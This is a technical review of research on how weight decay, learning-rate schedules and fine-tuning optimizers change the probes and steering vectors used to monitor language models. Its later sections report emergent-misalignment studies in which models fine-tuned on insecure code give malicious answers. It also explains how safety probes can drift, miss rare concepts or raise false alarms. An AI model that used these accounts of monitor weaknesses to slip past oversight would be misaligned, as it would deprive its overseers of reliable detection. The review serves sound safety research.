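The paper trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of a text, at each layer it examined. One task was to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the other was to sort news articles into four topics. The average accuracy on the two tasks tended to rise with weight decay at every layer in all five sets of models, though in some cases a slightly higher decay value gave the same or slightly lower accuracy. The paper plots the accuracies as curves but doesn't list their values, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

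### Can lower loss explain the better probes?

Stronger decay also lowered the loss, up to a point. In the shorter OLMo-2 runs, for example, the loss was lowest at a decay of 0.6, so probe accuracy may have risen up to that value partly because the models had learned more.

The longer OLMo-2 runs are better evidence because lower loss can't explain their results. Their loss rose from 2.609 at a decay of 0.1 to 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, yet the probes still tended to improve with decay. The model trained with a decay of 1.0 was also worse on five language benchmarks, averaging 56% compared with 61% at 0.1. One weakness is that Han and colleagues took the 0.1 model in this set from an earlier project and trained only the others.

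This comparison still does not match the models on loss. Matching them should be possible, because loss first falls and then rises as weight decay increases, so models on opposite sides of the minimum can have nearly equal losses. Han and colleagues found pairs of models with similar losses that performed differently after fine-tuning, but did not compare probes on those pairs.

### Results after safety fine-tuning

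Han and colleagues also tested how well the models took up safety training. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 general instructions mixed with 300, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 safety examples, then gave it 100 harmful prompts. A separate model scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn* (2026), a summary of the work, they report that models pretrained with stronger decay adapted better, as in their other fine-tuning tests, which here means that they gave less harmful responses.

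The harmfulness score measures what a model writes, so it does not show that a probe for harmfulness would be more accurate. The two may still be linked, because Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is easier when the base model separates the relevant categories and training only has to connect them to the right outputs. In support of this, models with more accurate probes for sentiment and topic also tended to do better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. If the same holds for safety, harmful and harmless requests should be easier to separate in the high-decay base models before safety training. Someone with access to the models could check this with a few hundred paired questions.

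### Smaller weights and the averaging timescale

Decay limits how large the weights can grow. Suppose each step adds an update of length ηu at right angles to a weight matrix W. The update adds η²u² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

‖W‖² = ηu² / (2λ)

Raising λ tenfold therefore shrinks the weights by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, once they reach this balance. In models like Llama-2, which normalize the input to each attention or feed-forward layer but not its output, smaller output matrices add shorter vectors to the residual stream. An alarm threshold or steering strength chosen for the old model could then be wrong for the new one, even if the concept direction had not changed.

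Decay also determines how long past updates affect the weights. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, showed that AdamW's rule can be rewritten as a moving average:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w + ηλq, where q = −(1/λ) · M / (√S + ε)

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each step keeps a fraction 1 − ηλ of the old weights and mixes in a new term q. After k more steps, its contribution has shrunk by a factor of about e^(−kηλ). The weights are therefore an average of the terms from roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is about 33,000 steps for a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1.

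Suppose all the text about a certain poison appears in the first 10,000 steps of a 100,000-step run. By the end, the updates from that text retain at most 6.7% of their original contribution at a decay of 0.1, and 0.03% at a decay of 0.3. Real concepts fade less because developers usually shuffle their data and other text reinforces related knowledge. Still, the decay timescale matters in practice. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured the final model's loss on data from each stage of training, and found that the decay timescale largely determines the shape of the resulting curve, while the timescales of Adam's running averages matter far less.

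*Power Lines* (2025) expresses the timescale as a fraction of the whole run:

τ = B / (ηλD)

where B is the number of tokens per batch and D the number of training tokens. Applying this formula to the OLMo-2 runs, with the peak learning rate of 0.0004, helps explain why the decay with the lowest loss was 0.6 in the short runs and 0.1 in the long ones. The timescale was 29% of the run in the first case and 25% in the second. This fits Wang and Aitchison's finding that the best timescale, measured in passes through the data, stays roughly constant as the dataset grows. The Llama-2 models fit less neatly, with values between 17% and 84%, though Han and colleagues tried few decay values near the best ones.

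At a weight decay of 1.0, the weights in the long OLMo-2 run averaged over only about 2.5% of training while the learning rate was at its peak. Probes for sentiment and topic still did well, probably because nearly every batch of web text contains examples of both. A concept that appears in one batch out of thousands would be a harder test.

These calculations also show why λ alone describes a recipe poorly. Wang and Aitchison proved that if multiplying all of a network's weights by a constant doesn't change its output, two runs give the same outputs when they have the same ηλ at every step and the same ratio of initial learning rate to initial weight size (ε must also scale to match). Transformers are only partly invariant to this scaling, but comparing ηλ between an old and a new recipe is still more informative than comparing λ. *Straight to Zero* (2025) points out that when the learning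 rate varies, an update's final contribution also depends on all the later learning rates.

### How decay can remove a rare concept

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied decay in a toy model that compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it:

h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Each row of W is the direction for one feature. The row's length is near 1 if the model represents the feature and near 0 if the model has dropped it. With 1,000 features and 10 to 100 dimensions, weak decay led to strong superposition, in which the model kept nearly all the features in overlapping directions. With strong decay, the model kept roughly as many features as it had dimensions and dropped the rarest ones.

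A single feature is enough to see why. Suppose it is present with probability p, has a strength v spread evenly between 0 and 2, and overlaps with no other feature. If its row has length r, the model reconstructs v as r²v, and the average squared error is (4/3)p(1 − r²)². Under gradient descent, decay acts like an added penalty of (λ/2)r². Minimizing the total gives

r² = 1 − 3λ / (16p), or r = 0 if p is below 3λ/16

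With λ = 0.01, a feature present in 10% of examples keeps a length of 0.99, and one present in 1% keeps 0.90. A feature present in fewer than 0.19% of examples disappears, because reconstructing it would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty. These numbers do not apply to language models, and Adam's rescaling makes frequency matter less. But the model that Liu and colleagues trained with a modified AdamW still dropped the rare features.

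Refitting a probe can't recover a dropped feature, because the activations no longer contain it. The remaining features become easier to read, because a probe that reads h along one feature's direction also picks up interference from every active feature that overlaps with it, and the dropped feature no longer adds any. So average probe performance on common concepts could improve while a probe for a rare concept falls to chance.

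However, the benefit to the remaining features is probably small. If the frequency of 1,000 features is inversely proportional to their rank, the rarest 500 account for only 9% of all occurrences. Dropping them removes about 9% of the interference, which raises the d′ of a probe on the remaining features by about 5% if the overlaps between those features stay the same. The loss of rare features is therefore probably not the main reason for Han and colleagues' better probes. Their results do not rule out such a loss, since sentiment and news topics are common enough to be among the last concepts to disappear.

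Liu and colleagues also looked for superposition in released language models from four families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the prediction head as the feature's direction. The models were in strong superposition, so even rare tokens kept their own direction. One reason may be that a language model rules out a token by giving it a low score, which it cannot do if the token's vector is zero. This protection might not extend to abstract concepts in the middle layers. The researchers did not compare models trained with different amounts of weight decay, so the toy model's central result remains untested in language models.

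Han and colleagues' measurements of attention matrices provide some indirect evidence. They measured the share of a matrix's singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. At a decay of 1.0, this share fell by about half for the product of the query and key matrices but stayed close to its maximum for the product of the value and output matrices, which writes to the residual stream. In the Llama-2 models, the value-output product lost most of its rank only when decay exceeded 1.0, which is also when performance dropped sharply. Moderate decay therefore does not seem to stop attention from writing in many directions, though a high-rank matrix can still carry no information about a particular concept.

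### Correlated concepts share directions

The features in Liu and colleagues' toy model occur independently, but real concepts tend to occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that in that case, weight decay favors directions shared between related concepts.

For example, suppose two words always appear together, and a toy model like the one above has to reconstruct both. If each has its own direction of length 1, the squared norms add up to 2. If both use the same direction, each with length 1/√2, the squared norms add up to 1. Each word then contributes a half to its own reconstruction and a half to the other's, so both come out at the correct value of 1. Weight decay favors this solution because the total is smaller. But if one of the words later appears alone, the model reconstructs both at 0.5, so its output is the same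 whichever word was present.

Representing d features separately takes a total squared norm of about d, while projecting them onto m shared dimensions takes only m. Prieto and colleagues tested this with autoencoders that compressed lists of the words in Wikipedia passages, drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary. With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

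Sharing directions can preserve part of a rare concept that would otherwise disappear. The autoencoder reconstructed "Beatles" reasonably well when the word appeared in a normal passage, but hardly at all when it appeared alone. Most of the evidence came from related words, such as the band members' surnames. Even poorly reconstructed words were usually in the right cluster, so being in the right cluster does not prove that a model represents a word accurately.

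This suggests that a model trained with strong decay could represent a rare poison mainly through general chemistry concepts. A safety probe would then catch questions about the poison but also raise false alarms on harmless chemistry questions, and it could miss a poison question that avoided the usual vocabulary. Testing the probe on pairs of poison and harmless chemistry questions would reveal the problem.

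Prieto and colleagues did not test this prediction in a large language model. They found similar clusters in a two-layer transformer, but they trained it to list the words it had already seen and used only one decay value, 0.05. Only one of the effects of decay on concepts discussed here, the improvement in sentiment and topic probes, comes from an experiment that varied decay in language models.

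### Weight decay under Muon

Decay works the same way under Muon as under AdamW, but the updates it averages are different:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηUVᵀ

Since UVᵀ has no singular value above 1, the singular values of W cannot grow past 1/λ. Muon may help rare concepts because it ignores the size of the gradient. Suppose two concepts produce steady gradients of size 1 and 0.01 in perpendicular directions, and λ is 0.1. Under gradient descent with decay, the corresponding singular values of W settle at 10 and 0.1. Under exact Muon, both approach 10. Real gradients are noisy and shrink as the model learns, so the advantage would be smaller in practice. No one appears to have tested whether Muon protects rare concepts from strong decay.

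The same λ can also give a very different timescale under Muon. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) used a learning rate of 0.01, so a decay of 0.1 gives a timescale of only 1,000 steps. A decay of 0.003 gives about 33,000 steps, the same as 0.1 in the AdamW example. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 0.003 also gave the lowest loss of the constant values tested, 2.674 compared with 2.756 for a decay of 0.1. PyTorch's option to match AdamW's step size avoids this mismatch.

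That study, published in November 2026, is mainly about decay that stops partway through training. In one run of the same model, the researchers applied a decay of 0.15 for the first 44% of the steps and then removed it. At that point, the loss was 0.26 higher than in a run without decay. It fell below the loss of that run only after 73% of training, and finished 0.028 below it and 0.026 below the best run with constant decay. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, decay during the first tenth of training improved the final loss, while the same amount of decay starting 60% of the way through made it worse.

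Smaller weights explain most of the delayed benefit of early decay. When decay stopped in the 1.4-billion-parameter run, the weight norms were 12–16% of those in the run without decay, and by the end they were still only 60–66% as large. Each later update changes smaller weights proportionally more, which raises the effective learning rate. In smaller models, the researchers took a checkpoint trained without decay and rescaled its weights to the norms that early decay had produced. This recovered 96% of the improvement with 162 million parameters and 91% with 405 million. The benefit may not extend to AdamW, where early decay helped a 162-million-parameter model but not a 405-million-parameter one.

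Arefin and colleagues measured loss, weight norms, relative update sizes and benchmark accuracy, but did not train probes or measure how activations represent any concept. With a decay of 0.15, the weights average updates over only about the last 670 steps, so rare concepts might be hard to read when decay stops. Updates no longer fade after that, so the same concepts could become readable again by the end of training. Developers should therefore test a monitor on the final model, since results from a mid-training checkpoint could be wrong.

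## Changing the learning rate or its schedule

A higher learning rate during fine-tuning moves a model's activations further from those of the base model than a lower rate does, even when both reach the same loss, so it is more likely to disturb probes and steering vectors made for the base model. The effect of the pretraining schedule is less clear. Probes can read several safety-related concepts early in pretraining, while the learning rate is still high. Truth becomes easier to read late in training, but developers usually change the training data when they lower the rate. The studies of pretraining checkpoints tested safety concepts such as truth, toxicity and sycophancy, but the main study of fine-tuning rates did not.

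### Fine-tuning at different rates

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with about a billion parameters each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They used the preferred responses from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They trained each model at several learning rates, holding each rate constant after 20 warmup steps, until the model overfitted or reached 30,000 steps. At any given fine-tuning loss, the models trained at higher rates did worse on six benchmarks of general ability.

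To find out how far the activations had moved, they computed the mean principal angle between the base model and the fine-tuned one. This takes the centered residual-stream activations of both models at one layer and finds the k directions with the most variance in each. If the rows of Q and Q′ are these two sets of directions, the singular values σᵢ of QQ′ᵀ are the cosines of the principal angles, and

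MPA = (1/k) Σ arccos(σᵢ)

For example, suppose the base model's two strongest directions are the first two axes of a three-dimensional space. Fine-tuning leaves the first in place and tilts the second by 30 degrees towards the third axis. The singular values are 1 and 0.87, so the principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees, and their mean is 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. The mean angle is 0 for identical models and can be at most 90 degrees.

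The angle grew as fine-tuning went on, and at any fixed loss it was larger for higher learning rates. The paper plots the angles but doesn't list their values, so the ordering by learning rate is clearer than the size of the effect.

The measure compares whole subspaces, so it can miss changes that matter to a probe. If fine-tuning rotated the two strongest directions by 90 degrees within their own plane, the mean principal angle would be 0, but a probe along one direction would now read the other. The angle can also rise without any concept's direction changing, if one direction gains enough variance to displace another from the top k. A harm direction with little variance might not be among the k directions.

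A second measurement partly answers this concern. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into thousands of features, few of which are active on any one input. Rofin and colleagues applied published autoencoders with about 16,000 features each to four layers of Gemma 3. The distance between the feature activations of the base and fine-tuned models correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle, and higher learning rates also produced a larger distance at equal loss. This is closer to how an old monitor would be used, because the same fixed encoder is applied to both models. However, the distance covers all features, so those related to harm may have moved more or less than the rest.

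### What a rotation does to an old probe

Suppose fine-tuning rotates the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests by 30 degrees, without changing how far apart they are. A probe along the old direction then keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation. It would keep half after a rotation of 60 degrees and none after 90.

How much accuracy the probe loses also depends on the noise. If the noise is the same in every direction, a d′ of 2 falls to 1.73 and the AUROC falls only from 0.92 to 0.89. But the old probe now has a component at right angles to the new harm direction, half as long as the probe itself, and it picks up any noise there. If the activations have a standard deviation of 5 in that perpendicular direction and 1 along the harm direction, d′ drops to 0.65 and the AUROC to 0.68. The harm done by the same angle can therefore vary widely between models. An old steering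 vector would push the activations 87% as far along the new direction as before, and would also push them by half its length in an unintended direction.

Such a rotation also affects real safety concepts, though refitting can correct for it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal direction in three language models during instruction tuning by measuring its cosine similarity to the original direction. The direction drifted in all three models, with the largest shift early in training. A higher learning rate might make it drift further, but this is an inference from Rofin and colleagues' results.

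### Why higher rates rotate features further

Rofin and colleagues varied the size of each of the first 100 steps of fine-tuning and measured the loss and the angle. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the step size. The loss fell by less and less as the step got larger, because it curves upwards along the step. A larger step therefore causes more rotation per unit of loss removed.

Suppose a step of size s rotates the activations by s degrees and lowers the loss by s − s²/2 units. A step of 0.2 then lowers the loss by 0.18, and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. Suppose also that the slope and curvature are the same at every step and that the rotations add up. Lowering the loss by 9 units then takes either 50 small steps, which rotate the activations by 10 degrees in total, or 18 large steps, which rotate them by 18 degrees.

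The curvature of the loss matters in the same way. If the curvature were five times as great, each small step would lower the loss by only 0.1, so lowering it by 9 units would take 90 small steps and the total rotation would again be 18 degrees. Rofin and colleagues confirmed this pattern by fine-tuning different pretraining checkpoints at the same learning rate. The later checkpoints, where the loss curved more sharply, rotated more for a given step size.

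In real fine-tuning, most of the difference between learning rates appeared in the first steps, so even a short run at a high rate could disturb a monitor.

Results from a toy model suggest that the features most at risk from a high learning rate are those a new task does not need. Rofin and colleagues gave a small linear network some features it needed for a new task and others it did not, then trained it on that task to near-zero loss. The network kept most of the unneeded features when trained with small steps but lost many of them with large steps. By analogy, fine-tuning a model on customer-service dialogues at a high learning rate might do the most damage to concepts those dialogues rarely involve, such as weapons.

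### Pretraining schedules and sharpness

A cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually, whereas a warmup-stable-decay schedule lowers it only near the end. The table compares both with a constant rate, showing each as a share of the peak. It ignores warmup and assumes that both decaying schedules end at zero. The last column assumes a linear decay over the final fifth of training.

| Share of training completed | Constant | Cosine | Warmup-stable-decay |
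|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 90% | 100% | 2% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

*Power Scheduler* (2024) notes that developers using a warmup-stable-decay schedule do not have to choose the length of the run in advance. NVIDIA used this kind of schedule for Nemotron 3 Ultra and lowered the learning rate over the last 5 trillion of 20 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Other developers follow a cosine schedule with a final linear decay, and the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) lists LLaMA 3 and OLMo 2 as examples.

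The schedule affects the sharpness of the loss, which is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. For a loss of hw²/2, where h is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, w overshoots the minimum by more at each step and training becomes unstable. A learning rate of 0.1 keeps training out of regions with a sharpness above 20, while a rate of 0.01 allows a sharpness of up to 200. As the rate falls, training can settle in sharper regions. It is uncertain whether language models follow this rule closely, because they train on small random batches with optimizers that rescale the steps.

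Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in pretraining checkpoints from five language models by adding slight noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the two models with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. The researchers also fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each. Across these checkpoints, forgetting and the mean principal angle rose suddenly at the point where the pretraining rate had begun to fall. If lower rates cause this change, a probe fit to a base model before safety training would tend to drift further when pretraining ended with a long decay.

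The direct test did not support that causal link. Rofin and colleagues took a SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant-rate phase and trained it for another 2,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens. One run kept the rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the second half. Sharpness was similar in both runs and fell slightly. They suspect that the runs were too short or that switching to a different dataset affected the result, and they do not claim to have shown causation. The released checkpoints are good evidence of when sharpness rose but weaker evidence that the schedule caused the rise.

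### The effective learning rate

The schedule alone doesn't determine how fast a model changes, because a step of a given size alters small weights proportionally more than large ones. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, divide the learning rate by the size of the weight matrix:

η_eff = η / ‖W‖

A run with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight norm of 50 has the same effective rate as one with a learning rate of 0.002 and a norm of 100. The researchers trained pairs of models with very different learning rates and weight norms over time, but with matching effective rates at every step. In all 26 comparisons, the average gap between the two loss curves was below 0.005. Changing only the random seed in one of the setups produced a gap of 0.011 to 0.016. The result held within AdamW, Muon and a sign-based optimizer,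 for models of up to a billion parameters, though it was less precise without certain normalization layers.

Schedule and weight decay are hard to separate, partly because the effective learning rate depends on the size of the weights. If the weights triple in size during a run with a constant learning rate, the effective rate falls to a third, as it would under a decaying schedule. Liu and colleagues trained a model without weight decay and adjusted its learning rate to match the effective rate of a model with a weight decay of 0.1. The two loss curves differed by only 0.0048 on average.

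The same reasoning may apply to fine-tuning. If a simple balance between updates and weight decay sets the size of the weights, a tenfold increase in decay makes them about 3.2 times smaller. Fine-tuning at the same learning rate would then make updates about 3.2 times larger relative to the weights, which might rotate concept directions further. No one appears to have tested this.

Matching the effective learning rate could make comparisons of probes fairer, since models with different schedules then have nearly equal losses throughout training. But Liu and colleagues measured only the loss, and the models' activations can still differ in length with the size of the weights.

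### Safety concepts during pretraining

Several studies have probed public checkpoints of a single model, which shows when concepts become readable and whether this coincides with a fall in the learning rate.

Simple moral distinctions become readable very early in training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested probes on OLMo-2 1B with pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000, the probes averaged about 95% accuracy across all layers. Pairs in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to protect a brother versus lying to humiliate him, took longer to become readable.

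Accuracy this close to the maximum can hide later changes, so Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much noise the activations could take before a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. This measure depends on the activations' magnitude, because the same amount of noise disrupts larger activations less. Activations in the late layers were about eight times as large as those in the early layers, and correcting for this removed most of the apparent difference in robustness between layers. Comparisons between checkpoints need the same correction if the activations' magnitude changes during training.

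In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained probes for truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness on 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, with no general jump near the end.

A concept can be readable early in training while its direction keeps changing. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed steering vectors for traits including "evil" and sycophancy at 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, but their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. The vectors changed less as training continued. This fits a finding in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) that weights change much more while the learning rate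 is constant than while it decays.

The early vectors still steered the final chat model. A steering vector can work despite a large angle, perhaps because several directions can produce the same trait. Vectors for "evil" from three kinds of prompt also all worked, even though their cosine similarities with one another were below 0.5.

### Does readability jump when the rate falls?

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) has the most detailed evidence about truth. Wu and Wei trained linear probes on up to a million factual statements. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the answer, such as whether a person served in the US Army or the Marine Corps. The table shows the probe error (1 minus the AUROC) for checkpoints of OLMo-3.

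| Checkpoint | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (10,000 and 15,000 steps) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of main pretraining | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of midtraining | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |

The error fell by about 30% after main pretraining in both models, so truth became clearly more readable late in training. But the timing does not fit a simple effect of the learning rate. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team planned the larger model's cosine schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped it at 5.5 trillion. By then, the rate had completed about 99% of its planned fall. The smaller model's rate also fell linearly in the last stage, which extended the length of text the model could handle, yet its probe error rose slightly from 0.105 to 0.111.

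Midtraining also used a new data mixture, and the team averaged the weights of two midtraining runs for the larger model. Either change could have made truth more readable.

Learning-rate decay may have changed the "evil" direction in the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion training tokens had almost no effect on the chat version of the model. *Apertus* (2025) places the final decay phase between 13.5 and 15 trillion tokens, so the direction may have changed around then. But the decay phase also used a different data mixture, which could explain the change, and vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy from before 13 trillion tokens mostly kept working.

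This overlap between schedule and data is common. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), pretraining ends at the peak learning rate, which then decays in a later phase that also adds longer documents and more reasoning data. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a sudden drop in loss when the learning rate began to fall and new data and longer context were introduced at the same time. The loss curve cannot show how much each change contributed, and neither could a probe's accuracy curve.

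Readability can also jump for reasons unrelated to the schedule. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on pairs of statements about made-up facts, usually either both true or both false. The models memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could separate true from false only after about 7,500, when its accuracy rose abruptly. The researchers argue that a model must know the facts before it can detect when a statement contradicts them and use that to predict whether the next statement will be false.

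*Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) is the closest study of the decay phase, but it measured next-token prediction instead of a safety concept. It fitted linear probes to every layer every 1,000 steps as the learning rate fell. The probes' predictions improved gradually, most in the final layers. A truth monitor might benefit less, because Wu and Wei found that truth was most readable 64% to 80% of the way through the Qwen2.5 models' layers, never at the last one.

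To isolate the schedule, researchers could train two copies of a checkpoint from the constant-rate phase on the same data, lowering the learning rate for only one. Rofin and colleagues used this design in a partial pretraining run, but they measured sharpness and did not train concept probes. The copy with the falling rate would probably reach a lower loss, so for a fair comparison, researchers would also need to train the other copy for longer, until its loss matched.

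## Changing the optimizer used for fine-tuning

Changing the fine-tuning optimizer can change how often a model misbehaves. In a 2026 study, researchers trained models on narrow harmful tasks, such as writing insecure code, and then asked them unrelated questions. The rate of misaligned answers varied sevenfold between optimizers. It was lowest with Muon and highest with Lion, which steps by the sign of an averaged gradient. The researchers did not train probes, but other work has found linear directions that carry much of this misalignment. Such directions would probably stay readable in a model fine-tuned with Muon, though a probe made for another model might miss part of the signal. No one appears to have tested this.

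### Emergent misalignment and how researchers measure it

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the effect depends on the apparent intent as well as the code.

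Researchers usually have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance, as recounted in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rates also depend on the judge and the thresholds, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Comparisons within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

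### How low-rank adapters work

The optimizer study used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ is m × n, then A is m × r and B is r × n, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. One factor starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The product AB has at most r nonzero singular values, so the adapter can change the layer's output along at most r directions.

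The optimizer affects how evenly the adapter uses those directions. Soft effective rank measures this evenness, and is computed here from singular values instead of variances. For example, a rank-4 adapter with singular values 9, 1, 1 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.3.

Muon equalizes the singular values of a matrix's update, but *Approximate Muon with low-rank adapters* (2026) points out that the LoRA form generally makes this impossible for the whole layer. The simple alternative is to apply Muon to A and B separately. In *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) found that this still spreads out the adapter's update, which is the product of A and B. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base and LLaMA-3.2-1B with rank-8 adapters, and the effective rank stayed close to 8 in every layer with Muon but less consistently with AdamW.

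They explain this with a simplified problem in which AB has to match a target matrix. Under an idealized version of Muon, all the singular values grow at nearly the same rate, so those with the smallest targets reach them first. Ordinary gradient descent learns the largest first. So if training stops early, gradient descent leaves an adapter with a few strong directions, while Muon leaves one with many directions of similar strength.

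### Misalignment rates under different optimizers

Jason, the lead author of the optimizer study, summarized it in a post on the forum LessWrong. Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney tested 128 combinations of four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, four optimizers, four datasets that cause emergent misalignment and two batch sizes. The optimizer mattered more than the model and often more than the dataset. In a comparison of 12 models from three families, with 270 million to 235 billion parameters, all models above a billion parameters had roughly the same misalignment rate.

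Models with a lower training loss tended to be more misaligned, so an optimizer that learned the harmful task poorly would look safer than it was. But the optimizers still differed substantially in misalignment at equal training loss. Learning rate and batch size, by contrast, seemed to affect misalignment only through the final loss.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that no learning-rate schedule gave meaningfully better alignment at a similar or lower loss. The study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several cosine and cyclic schedules. In contrast, Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates move activations further even at equal loss. The models and training methods differed, but the results suggest that activations can change in ways that the misalignment rate does not measure.

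Muon's rate might also be low because fine-tuning with it made some malicious answers incoherent, so they no longer counted as misaligned. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that fine-tuning with Muon disrupts what a model learned in pretraining with Adam. LoRA narrows the performance gap between Muon and Adam, so this problem may be small here, but a comparison at equal training loss does not rule it out.

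### Concentrated and spread-out updates

Jason proposes that misalignment depends on how concentrated the adapter's update is. Adam and Lion put most of the update into a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. The three optimizers ranked in the same order by concentration as by misalignment.

To test whether concentration causes misalignment, the researchers added a term to the training loss that favored flatter singular values. With Adam and Lion, the term made the models substantially better aligned and barely raised the training loss. With Adam and the insecure-code data, it removed the misalignment completely. This is stronger evidence than the matching order, because the optimizer stayed the same while the spectrum changed. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) also trains adapters to have a higher effective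 rank, but to reduce forgetting.

Two results do not fit the explanation:

- *Lion.* Even with the extra term, models trained with Lion remained much more misaligned than those trained with Muon.
- *SGD.* SGD produced the most concentrated updates of all, yet its models were far better aligned than the others, and flattening the spectrum made them worse.

The SGD runs also had much higher losses, so they may have aligned well partly because they learned little. That would not explain why flattening hurt. Jason notes that SGD was the only optimizer tested without any form of momentum, which might explain some of the difference. Concentration therefore seems to be one cause of misalignment among several.

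### Evidence from adapters of different rank

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) limited the number of available directions instead of changing the optimizer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, both with adapters of four different ranks and by updating all the weights.

They also computed a difference-of-means direction from the activations on misaligned and aligned answers. They call it the persona direction because it seems to represent a malicious character. The last column of the table shows the cosine between this direction and the average change in activations from fine-tuning. A positive value means fine-tuning moved the model towards the persona.

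| Method | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | – | −0.10 |

The higher-rank models answered many questions with code, which rarely counts as misaligned, so the column for coherent prose matters. The misalignment rate fell in that column too.

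Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Strengthening a malicious character that the model already represents takes less capacity and also lowers the loss, but it affects every topic. The same reasoning could explain why a concentrated update causes more misalignment than a spread-out one of the same rank. However, the pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment rates stayed at or below about 2% for every rank.

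A different dataset gave the opposite result. When Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights on bad medical advice, about 22% of answers were misaligned. They then kept only the strongest directions of that update, and the misalignment rate rose steadily with the number they kept. So a spread-out update can also cause broad misalignment, which counts against Jason's suggestion that emergent misalignment may require a low-rank change. The flattening term's complete success also calls for caution, because it was on insecure code, which caused almost no misalignment when Drake and Eberstadt updated all the weights.

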